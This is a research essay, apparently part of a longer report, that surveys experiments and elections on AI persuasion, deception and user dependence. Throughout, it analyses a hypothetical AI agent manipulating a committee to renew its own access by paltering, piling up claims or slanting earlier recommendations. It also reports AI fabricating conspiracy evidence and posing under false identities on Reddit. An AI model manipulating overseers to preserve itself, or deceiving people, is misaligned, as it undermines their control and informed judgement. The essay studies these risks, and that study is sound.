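To test how persuasive an AI system is, experimenters randomly split a large number of strangers into two groups. One group talks to a system that is trying to change their minds, and the other talks to one about something unrelated. Any difference between the groups' opinions afterwards, beyond what chance would produce, is the effect of the persuasion. An investigator can't make a comparison like this for the committee, because its year can't be rerun without the agent. Experiments like this measure efficacy, which is how far a system's influence changes what people believe or do. Most of them study persuasion by argument, which may be legitimate, so the size of the effect is not a measure of manipulation.

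### The picture up to the middle of 2025

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that compared language models with human persuaders. On average, the models were 0.02 standard deviations more persuasive than the humans, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09, so any average lead for either side was probably small.

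The average covers studies that differ a great deal. The literature search ended in May 2025, and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In seven of the twelve comparisons, participants read a single message and could not reply. When Hölbling and colleagues analysed model, format and topic together, the models had a larger advantage in conversations than in single messages, but the researchers warn that twelve results are too few for this analysis.

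Nearly half of the participants came from one paper, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025). In its first study, people either discussed immigration with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or watched a video of a teacher giving a personal reason for supporting the same policy. The chatbot and the video were about equally persuasive. This is a sensible way to compare a chatbot with a campaign advertisement, but it doesn't show how persuasive the chatbot is compared with a skilled person in a live conversation.

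### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran that contest in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. They preregistered all four, recording their plans before collecting data. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic. The persuasive conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

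The researchers tried to make the human competition strong. They ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 lay people to find the best persuaders. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and earned bonuses based on how well they did relative to the AI. The professional canvassers had typically each held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

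| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary lay people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row compares the debaters only with the AI systems in the same experiment, which they had trailed by 6.0 points before coaching. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved people, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with about 50% more claims, but their improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

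No individual human did better than the AI either. The highest estimate for any human, a coached debater, was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

These are strong results for text conversations between strangers. They may not carry over to a committee, where a treasurer the members have trusted for years would have an advantage that none of the debaters had. The software also stopped the humans from pasting prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply, which kept out AI-written answers but slowed the humans down.

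### From opinions to actions

The committee's agent needs votes, and people who change their opinions don't always change what they do. Hackenburg and colleagues measured behavior in their fourth experiment by giving participants a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for that charity. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by just under 7 pence.

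The AI was thus more than three times as effective, but that ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly have been from about 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The gap of roughly 15 pence is more certain. The sums were also tiny, and participants had only just received the money. Someone who gives away 60 pence of an unexpected pound might not set up a monthly payment from their own account.

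*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tested another kind of action by having AI models ask people to sign real British petitions, and found sizeable effects. Hackenburg and colleagues report that this earlier work also found that AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour can be uncorrelated, and that conversations dense with information were less effective at getting people to act. So for the donation experiment, they told the AI to concentrate on what a gift would achieve. An agent that convinced the committee that its project was worthwhile might still lose the vote, because the members could agree and still decide to save the money.

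### Many claims, delivered quickly

The clearest evidence about why AI persuades so well comes from the 2026 experiments, which tested it with limits on the length and speed of its messages. Without those limits, the AI wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while elite debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of about 1.7 points either way. Because they applied both limits together, the experiment can't show whether length or speed mattered more.

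The limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims the AI made per conversation from about 37 to 12, counting statements such as "The project used 40% of last quarter's budget" but not "the project is exciting". Across thirteen groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. Once the analysis adjusted for this number, AI and humans no longer clearly differed in persuasiveness.

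An earlier, larger set of experiments had similar results. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults across 707 political issues, randomly varying the strategy the model was told to use. An instruction to supply facts and evidence shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Some strategies from the psychology of persuasion, such as recasting an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the plain instruction.

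They also compared conversations with single 200-word messages. Conversations were 41% more persuasive with GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5. This helps explain why the meta-analysis, which relied heavily on single messages, found so little.

Bigger models were more persuasive, but later training mattered more than size. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add about 1.6 points to a baseline of 10.6. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but given different later training by OpenAI, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a second model to predict how persuasive a reply would be, and used it to pick the best of at least twelve candidates at each turn. This made a small model that anyone can download about as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. Building a persuasive AI system therefore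 doesn't require the resources of a leading laboratory.

### The cost in accuracy

In the 2025 experiments, an AI fact-checker whose ratings agreed well with professionals' judged 81% of the claims accurate. The changes that made models more persuasive tended to lower that figure. When the newer version of GPT-4o was told to focus on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, with about 22 claims per conversation. Nearly 30% of those claims were inaccurate.

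The false claims may have been a by-product of making so many claims rather than the reason people changed their minds. To check, the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, and it became no more persuasive. This is weak evidence because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

The evidence is clearer that false claims did little to put people off. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up. The total number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. These results suggest that if the committee's agent added a dozen invented figures to an honest case, the members would probably not notice.

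Instructing an AI to be truthful does not ensure that the claims it uses to persuade people are accurate. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned voters to talk with an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates in a national election. The American part involved more than 2,300 people before the 2024 presidential election. The AI was instructed to be truthful, but Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* notes that it did not always present accurate facts. The study's published peer-review file, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, describes the AI that argued for Donald Trump as the less accurate one. Two commentators quoted by Nature Asia (2025) suggest that such a difference can come from imbalances in models' knowledge.

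The effects in America were modest. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Trump supporters who talked to the AI backing Kamala Harris moved almost four points towards her on a 100-point scale, and Harris supporters moved towards Trump by roughly half as much. In Canada and Poland, the average shift was about ten points. Arguments based on facts persuaded people more than discussion of the candidates' personalities, as they had in the British experiments.

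### Personalisation and labels

Tailoring AI's message to each listener, which people often worry about, made little difference to its persuasiveness in the 2025 experiments. The researchers gave models a participant's starting opinion and reasons, and in some versions trained them with nine further facts, such as age and party. Tailoring added an average of 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

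The earlier *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reported more positive results for personalization. People rated AI-written political messages as more persuasive when the messages matched their ideology, and said they would give more to the politician who used them. But participants judged only single messages, and the extra donation was only about $2 out of $100, even for a sizeable difference in ideology.

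These results don't settle how persuasive a system could be after working with someone for a long time. Even without a profile, an AI responds to what the other person says, so the "generic" version in these conversations was already partly tailored. Nine facts about a stranger are also much less than the committee's agent would learn from months of drafting the members' letters and keeping their records, perhaps including which member hates conflict and which one never reads past the first page.

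Labels seem to offer little protection. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gallegos and colleagues, which found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. The AI in the three-country experiment persuaded voters even though they knew it would try to. A label also fails the disclosure test, because it discloses who wrote a message but not how the writer chose its contents. People might reject a claim if they knew a system had picked it for its effect on them, yet accept the same claim if they knew only that it came from an AI.

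A chatbot may also influence people when there is no attempt at persuasion to label. Hackenburg and colleagues cite studies by Potter and colleagues (2024) and by Yousefi and Madsen (2026) as evidence that ordinary conversations with chatbots can shift people's political views. The title of the later study describes the chatbots as "not prompted to persuade". A committee that asked its agent for a neutral summary of the arguments could be influenced by a slant that nobody had requested.

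### How long the effects last

A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants in the 2025 experiments still showed 36% to 42% of the original change in their opinions. The peer-review file for the voter study gives a similar figure, about a third.

In the longest follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the 2026 experiments again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, and 2,782 people from the three opinion experiments answered. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers also made a new offer of £1 to participants in the donation experiment and found no remaining effect from either the AI or the canvassers. They had not preregistered this follow-up, but its results make it less likely that participants had just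 been telling the experimenters what they wanted to hear.

A loss of 85% within a year would matter much less to the committee's agent than to someone trying to change a country's opinions permanently. The agent needs the members to agree only until they vote, and it could talk to them again every morning. None of these experiments tested whether repeated conversations maintain or increase the effect.

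### Whether persuasion by volume is manipulation

Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote* summarises the two December papers as showing that chatbots persuade more by accumulating factual claims than by psychological manipulation. If so, the experiments may mostly measure rational persuasion. People should change their minds when they hear good evidence, and it would be more worrying if they didn't. An AI that knows more than a human debater should therefore change more minds.

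Listeners need to be able to inspect the evidence they are given. A participant who receives 37 claims in a quarter of an hour gets a new one about every 25 seconds and can hardly look them all up. Argyle argues in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* that the democratic ideal of people yielding only to the better argument works only if they can consider reliable information about many positions. In most of these experiments, participants heard one side from a persuader whose claims they had no practical way to check.

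Hackenburg and colleagues say their data fit several explanations for why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little to the case, or a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that convinces a particular listener. People might also treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, whatever the arguments are. The first two explanations are compatible with good judgement, but the third is a mental shortcut. A system that exploited it by piling up weak claims would bypass people's judgement, even if every claim were true.

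The follow-up provides slight evidence against the last explanation. Opinions that people form without much thought tend to fade faster, and the AI's effect did not fade faster than the humans'. But by then both effects were so small that the comparison is not very informative.

The rival accounts of manipulation also lead to different conclusions about the same experiment. On the hidden-influence view, an AI that openly tries to persuade someone and tells the truth isn't manipulating them, but on Klenk's account it could still be. The model that chose among twelve replies in the 2025 experiments picked the one it predicted would change the listener's opinion most, whether or not that reply gave a good reason, much like the company testing its cancellation pages. The size of a ten-point effect therefore doesn't show whether it came from honest argument, manipulation or both.

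### When the AI argues for something false

Experiments in which the AI is free to lie are more direct evidence about engineered consent. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI then argued for or against the theory, and participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after. Automated fact-checking in the first three of the four studies classed 91% of the theories as false.

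The AI was allowed to invent evidence in every version except the third study, where its instructions required accurate and truthful arguments.

| Model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory (points) | Fall in belief when it argued against (points) | Claims for the theory that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
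| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |

GPT-4o was about as good at promoting the theories as at debunking them when it was allowed to invent evidence, and OpenAI's standard safeguards made no detectable difference. Debunking did have one advantage in the first study, where 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory changed their belief by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

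Every participant began undecided, so these figures don't show whether an AI could win over a firm sceptic. The researchers also didn't include a control group that talked about something unrelated, because earlier experiments of the same kind had found almost no change in such groups. They told the models what to argue, so the results show what the models can do on request, not how often they mislead people unprompted.

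In the first two studies, participants rated the misleading AI's arguments as stronger and more informative than the debunking AI's, and in the first study their trust in AI rose more after talking to the misleading one. But when Costello and colleagues combined all four studies, the debunking AI got the better ratings, so it isn't clear which of the two people prefer. Neither result suggests that participants could tell when an AI was misleading them, even though the consent form had warned them all that the information might not be accurate.

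People were more careful about what they would say in public. In the fourth study, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to post it. After a debunking conversation, the proportion who would post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points. After Claude or Grok argued for the theory, it rose by only about 9 points, which could have been due to chance. A committee member might likewise come to believe a false report but hesitate to repeat it to the auditors.

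### Corrections and accuracy rules

For ethical reasons, Costello and colleagues told everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory that the AI had probably misled them. A second AI then rebutted the false claims. In the first study, belief then fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below its level before the experiment. In the fourth study, participants who had heard the case against their theory also had a corrective conversation, but it did not reverse their change of mind.

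This is close to an experimental version of the disclosure test. Once people learned how the AI had persuaded them, the beliefs it had produced by misleading them collapsed, but those it had produced by debunking did not. It isn't a pure test, because the second AI was also persuading people. Belief fell below its starting point, which suggests that the second conversation did more than remove the effect of the lies.

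The correction also came under ideal conditions, immediately and from a second AI that had the whole transcript and instructions to find the false claims. If a committee had renewed the agent's access because of a false report, somebody would first need to discover that the report was false. Since all the misled participants heard the correction before leaving, the experiment can't show how long their false beliefs would have lasted without it.

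Preventing the false claims in the first place worked fairly well. Instructions to be accurate reduced GPT-4o's ability to promote conspiracy theories by roughly two-thirds and hardly changed its ability to debunk them. This was partly because in 15% of conversations the model didn't argue for the theory as instructed, often arguing against it once it began to set out the facts. GPT-5.2 behaved similarly without an instruction to be accurate. It tried to promote the theory in only about a fifth of conversations, and people assigned to hear its case for a theory ended up believing it 14 points less.

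But an accuracy rule still left room to mislead. When the model did argue for the theory under the rule, its effect was 64% as large as that of standard GPT-4o, which could invent evidence. It persuaded people partly by stressing suggestive facts, leaving out context, and placing true statements side by side so that they implied something false, which Costello and colleagues call paltering. The committee's agent could do the same by accurately reporting that renewal has no licence fee and that last quarter's bill was the lowest of the year, without mentioning that the price doubles next month. A member who checked both statements would find them true, and would discover the problem only by asking about something the report had left out.

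## Field trials and elections

People in the laboratory experiments had agreed to discuss a political topic with whoever the researchers paired them with, so the experiments measured only how much people changed their minds once they were listening. Outside the laboratory, a persuader has to get people's attention first. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* calls getting attention "receive" and changing minds "accept". If one person in fifty listens, and those who listen move by ten points, the average shift across everyone is 0.2 points.

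### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group had a custom chatbot that covertly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy, but only when the topic came up naturally. A second group had an ordinary chatbot. A third had the ordinary chatbot and then a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

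The covert chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations over the eight weeks, while the one open conversation shifted them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points.

If the three groups were about equal in size, a simple comparison of two of them would have a margin of error of roughly 0.09 standard deviations, so the covert effect may well have been zero. Adjusting for people's initial opinions would narrow that margin. Even a one-point shift could decide a close election, but the experiment is strong evidence against a large effect.

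Kalla's explanation is that chatbots can't force their users into openly persuasive conversations. Survey experiments arrange such conversations, so they probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracies.

The two kinds of persuasion also differed in timing. The open conversation came after the weeks of ordinary use, so its effect had less time to fade. The earlier experiments found that more than half of such an effect disappears within a month. The covert chatbot might also have been less persuasive because it hid its purpose, if that meant arguing less directly.

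Secrecy by itself probably didn't weaken Kalla's covert chatbot. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,500 British people talked to a chatbot that argued for an assigned position. All three groups used the same chatbot and differed only in what the researchers told them about it. Telling people that the chatbot was meant to persuade them made it less persuasive. In the earlier study, labelling messages as AI-generated had no such effect, which suggests that people react more to the purpose of a message than to the fact that a machine wrote it. Hiding the purpose of Kalla's chatbot should therefore have made it more persuasive.

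The most likely reason for the weak result is that the covert chatbot had too few chances to discuss economic policy, which rarely comes up when someone mostly asks about recipes and spreadsheets. A chatbot that kept steering the conversation towards the policy would have had more chances to argue, but its users would also have been more likely to notice or to stop using it.

### The Reddit experiment

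In an experiment that became public in 2025, University of Zurich researchers used anonymous accounts to post AI-written comments on Reddit's forum r/ChangeMyView, without telling anyone that an AI was involved. Users of the forum post an opinion and invite others to talk them out of it, and they can publicly credit a comment that changes their mind.

The AI also lied about itself. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings but (probably) not in the world* (Linch, 2026), an assessment for the research organisation Forethought, lists some of the identities it claimed: a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Reddit later allowed the forum's moderators to release an archive of the comments. In more than two-thirds of the comments, the AI claimed an identity or appealed to the reader's, and in nearly all of them it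 claimed some kind of authority.

The researchers claimed the AI was more persuasive than 98% of the forum's users. They dropped the study after a backlash over experimenting on people without their consent, so the figure never went through peer review.

Even if the figure is accurate, it is easy to misread. A commenter can outperform 98% of users and still fail to change most people's minds, because most comments in such a debate persuade no one. The researchers also didn't randomly assign people to hear from a human or an AI. Users choose which posts to answer, and many write a quick objection and leave, whereas an AI can write a full reply every time. Public credit for a comment also doesn't show how long the change of mind lasted.

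Linch compares the result with an OpenAI test in which contractors rated written arguments like those on the forum. GPT-4o's arguments ranked at about the 78th percentile of human ones, and Linch takes the higher live figure as a sign that experiments can underestimate what a model can do. This is possible, but the two tests measured different things. The contractors judged how good an argument looked, while forum users reported that an argument had persuaded them, perhaps because it seemed to come from someone with personal experience of the subject.

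The experiment is therefore poor evidence of how persuasive AI is, but better evidence of how readily it can deceive. An AI told false stories about itself in a forum full of people who enjoy finding flaws in arguments, and the deception lasted long enough for the researchers to collect their results. A user who changed her mind because she trusted a counsellor's experience would have had reason to change it back once she learned the counsellor did not exist, so her agreement would fail the disclosure test even if the rest of the argument was sound.

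### The 2026 midterm elections

In the American midterm elections of 3 November 2026, campaigns and foreign governments used AI on voters who had not volunteered for a study. The evidence is observational, so it documents what they tried much better than what effect it had.

Text messages most closely resembled the laboratory conversations. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes how a campaign gives a vendor its speeches, press releases and website, and an AI agent then uses that material to text voters and answer their replies. Vector Political, a Democratic firm, sent more than 3 million texts, which led to about 35,000 conversations. The campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts, and about 400 people, or 1.7%, had a conversation with the agent.

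If each of those 400 people had moved by ten points, as in a typical laboratory conversation, the average shift among everyone the campaign texted would have been 0.17 points. Ten points is a generous assumption, because people who answer a campaign's texts may already support it.

A partner at Vector said that 10% to 20% of the people who answered stayed in the conversation for at least an hour, about four times as long as a typical conversation in the experiments with expert persuaders. He also described a woman who told the agent about coming to terms with her parents' racism, which she said she had never told anyone. The agent had identified itself as a digital assistant, but campaigns can receive full transcripts, and someone confiding in a machine may not realise how many people will read what she writes.

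None of these figures shows whether the texts changed any votes. One vendor's system used each conversation to score the voter's support for the candidate from 0 to 100, so a high score could mean that the agent had persuaded the voter or that the voter already supported the candidate. A campaign could have learned more by not texting a random tenth of its list and polling both groups afterwards.

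AI-made advertisements reached far more people. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, identified close to 300 of them, and that more than $187 million was spent promoting them. Spending in 2024 was about $50,000. NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that over 90% of the 2026 money supported Republicans, many of whom lost in a Democratic landslide.

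Strategists from both parties told NHPR that the advertisements had not been pivotal or memorable. Many were absurd. One showed the Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed, who went on to win, hiding with his allies in a Trojan horse with a banner reading "DEFINITELY NOT COMMUNISM".

Election results are a poor measure of an advertisement's effect. In the Republican Senate primary in Texas, an advertisement supporting Ken Paxton showed his rival John Cornyn dancing with a Democrat, and Paxton won. He then released several deepfakes of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, and lost. Paxton might have won the primary without the advertisement, and he might have lost to Talarico by more without the deepfakes.

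Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, tries to get around this problem by comparing the results with the polls. If AI messages had changed many minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, since they paid for most of the messages. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is reasonable evidence against a large late swing but weak evidence about anything smaller, because polls can be wrong by several points for other reasons. The comparison also misses the effect of any advertisement that voters saw before being polled, since the polls would already have included it.

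The advertisements also differed from the laboratory experiments. An AI produced the pictures, but people usually decided what the pictures should show, and viewers couldn't argue back. The advertisements' failure is therefore weak evidence of how persuasive an AI would be in conversation.

Foreign campaigns had trouble finding an audience. CNA reports that three China-linked groups of accounts on X drew attention mainly from within their own circles. Doppelgänger, a Russian state-backed operation, used more than 50 fake accounts and over 1,000 bots to spread more than 150,000 posts aimed at American, Israeli and French politics. A campaign linked to Iran published about 100 articles under invented names, mostly about relations with the United States rather than the midterms. Earlier campaigns had the same problem. Tadepalli notes that none of the five operations in OpenAI's first report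 on the subject, from 2024, scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread, and that many used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts.

These are only the campaigns that have been detected. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist quoted by CNA, points out that others may come to light much later, and that their targets have a reason to keep quiet. Saifuddin Ahmed, another researcher in the field, thinks the greater danger is a gradual loss of trust in institutions, which election results can't measure. A survey cited by NHPR found that about 61% of Americans were concerned that deepfakes had affected the election. That worry may itself be harmful, even if few votes changed.

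Many voters also used ordinary chatbots that no campaign controlled. Princeton researchers had 160 ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races ask the same political questions from their own accounts, and repeated the exercise with 167 users after the election. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) gives preliminary results. Before the election, when users said which issue mattered most to them and asked whom to vote for, ChatGPT named the better match in 2 of 576 answers. After the election, when users asked whom they should have voted for, it named the better match in 34 of 616 answers, mostly Democrats.

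Before the election, ChatGPT's answers aligned more with users' political leanings when it could draw on its stored memories of them. Afterwards, the effect was small enough to be due to chance. A chatbot that leans towards each user's existing views won't swing an election in one direction, though it may make people more confident in those views than the evidence warrants.

### The dispute over the gap

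In an assessment published a month before the midterms, Linch ranks current AI somewhere between the median person and the median professional at persuasion, well below what the contests with champion debaters suggest. Linch accepts that AI beats professionals at narrow tasks in contrived settings, but gives more weight to how little influence AI seems to have had in the world. Linch describes this overall judgement as uncertain.

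People disagree partly because they mean different things by persuasion. Linch includes capturing attention, building relationships and changing what a whole society takes for granted. By that standard, a system that wins every debate but can't get anyone to debate it is a mediocre persuader, even though it would look superhuman in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

Tadepalli attributes most of the gap to attention. People in experiments have volunteered to read long, detailed messages, probably don't hold their views very strongly, and trust the AI as a source by default. A canvasser has none of these advantages. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) similarly argue in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that most research relies on enforced exposure and ignores whether people consider it legitimate for a campaign to contact them through an AI. People who resent the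 contact may stop listening before they hear the argument.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, agrees that attention is the main bottleneck. The article cites an estimate that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with about $100 by traditional methods. That saving of a quarter to a half is useful to a campaign, but it is much smaller than the very low price of an AI conversation would suggest, because the campaign still has to find people willing to talk.

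The reply to the sceptics is that ethical rules have kept researchers from testing AI's full ability to manipulate people. An ethics board would be unlikely to approve an experiment in which an AI pretends to be a grieving widow, befriends someone for six months and then asks for money. Linch argues that the Zurich experiment was more realistic because it was unethical, as anyone using AI for a takeover would also act unethically.

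This is a fair point about the most effective tactics, and the weak results from elections don't fully answer it. Campaigns have reputations to protect, and most of the advertisements were too crude to deceive anyone. But the foreign operations used fake identities freely and still failed to find readers. Lying can make a message more convincing to its readers without attracting more of them. The tactics that could both reach people and convince them are slow ones, such as a false friendship in which the target chooses to come back every day. Neither the experiments nor the elections tested these tactics properly.

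On present evidence, the sceptics have the better case about mass politics. Kalla's experiment supports them most directly, because it used random assignment and gave participants access to the persuader for eight weeks. It is a weaker guide to other settings because it depended on how often one topic came up.

### When the audience is a few officials

The committee's agent already has the members' attention, because they ask it for figures, drafts and advice every working day. Preparing the papers for the renewal vote is part of its job, so it doesn't have to look for a chance to influence the vote. It also needs to persuade only a handful of people.

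Suppose the committee has five members, all inclined to end the agent's access, and the agent has the same independent chance of persuading each one. It needs three to switch. If the chance is 1%, matching the covert chatbot's effect in Kalla's experiment, the agent wins about once in 100,000 votes. If it is 21%, matching the open conversation, the agent wins about 7% of the time. At 60%, it wins about 68% of the time. These figures are rough because real members influence one another, but the agent's chance of winning depends heavily on which experiment the committee resembles.

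The 60% comes from an Anthropic experiment, which the Ukrainian news site Obozrevatel describes in *AI Is Imperceptibly Manipulating Our Decisions*. Fifty professional analysts used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to judge whether an advisory scheme had made a fictional cooperative's farms more productive. They had to make four technical choices, such as which measure of productivity to use and how to weight the data, each with two defensible options. Without the analysts' knowledge, a coin toss decided which option the agent would favour for each choice. The agent had to argue persuasively for that option without distorting the data, and to give way if the evidence favoured the other one.

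The analysts made the same choice as the agent 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance if the agent had no influence. Those who already had an opinion abandoned it in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed and in 6% when it agreed. Afterwards, 52% considered the final recommendation more their own than the AI's, yet the agent had influenced them about as much as it had the others. Although 77% had used the agent's arguments in at least one answer, only 15% openly said so.

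These numbers are much larger than anything from the elections, but they don't show that an agent can steer professionals to any decision. Both options were reasonable, so an analyst lost little by following the agent's advice. The researchers had also deliberately strengthened the agent's leanings to make its influence measurable, and they warned against assuming the same effect in everyday work. By the final question, whether to extend the scheme to every farm, the analysts had results and a threshold to compare them with. When the agent recommended extending it, 54% said yes, compared with 36% when it advised against. With only 50 people, that difference could be chance.

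However, the agent's earlier advice could have affected those results. An agent that wanted its access renewed might have less success arguing for renewal on the day of the vote than recommending, months earlier, which costs to count or which quarter to use for comparison. Each recommendation might be defensible, and the members might remember each decision as their own. An investigator would therefore learn little from interviewing them, and would do better to check whether the agent's recommendations all favoured renewal.

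People also seem to question chatbots rarely, even on public matters. Al Jadeed's *40 Million Messages: What Do People Ask ChatGPT?* reports a Rutgers University study of about 40 million messages from some 74,000 Americans. Users objected to an answer in 1.6% of conversations about politics, law and government, and asked for supporting evidence in 0.22%. Many questions have simple answers, and people can check a claim elsewhere without telling the chatbot, so these low rates do not necessarily show misplaced trust. The sample also may not represent all American users, let alone officials who are answerable for a decision.

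A better test would take place inside an institution. Researchers could randomly vary which option an agent favours in the papers it prepares, tell the officials beforehand that they might do so, and compare the decisions over a year. The warning would make the officials more careful than usual, so the results would probably underestimate the agent's influence. Without the warning, the researchers would be experimenting on people without their knowledge, as Zurich's researchers did on Reddit, but with real public decisions at stake.

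## Evidence on dependence

An AI agent can get what it wants from a committee without persuading its members. If they can no longer run their meetings without it, they will probably renew its access whatever its reports contain, and the company that supplies it can raise the price with little risk of losing them. It is hard to tell from published studies whether current systems make people this dependent, partly because researchers use "dependence" to mean at least four different things.

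### Four kinds of reliance

Frequent use is the easiest kind of dependence to measure and matters least. A treasurer who consults the agent twenty times a day gives it twenty chances to influence her, but she may still replace it tomorrow with a better one. Control requires leverage, the power to get concessions from people because refusing would leave them worse off, and frequent use alone provides very little of it.

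Emotional attachment to a chatbot gives its provider more leverage than usefulness alone. Someone who would grieve the loss of a particular chatbot has a reason to accept a price rise even if a rival product does everything equally well, so competition offers limited protection.

Loss of skill may matter less than people expect. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) do not consider people disempowered if they can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation. If the committee's staff have forgotten how to take minutes but a dozen rival agents could do it, the committee depends on AI without giving any single supplier much leverage over it.

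Loss of alternatives provides the most leverage, and the exit test checks for it. If the agent holds the only usable records, members have to keep it even if they dislike it and could do its work themselves. Losing a skill becomes dangerous when there is also no substitute for that skill.

When people depend on an AI system, the leverage usually belongs to its owner, who can change the price, the terms or the system itself. The system benefits only if people's reliance keeps it running or if it can set conditions on its help. The owner's interests and the system's can conflict, because users' attachment to a system may make it harder for the owner to switch it off.

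### Trials of chatbot use

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, compulsive use, and emotional dependence, which covered distress at separation from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it.

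Participants who used the chatbot more each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, and someone having a lonely month may well talk to a chatbot more. The preregistered questions in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper, concern the effects of voice and of personal topics, which the researchers did assign at random.

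On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the month and socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so the study cannot show whether chatbot use caused either change. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the season as other possible causes.

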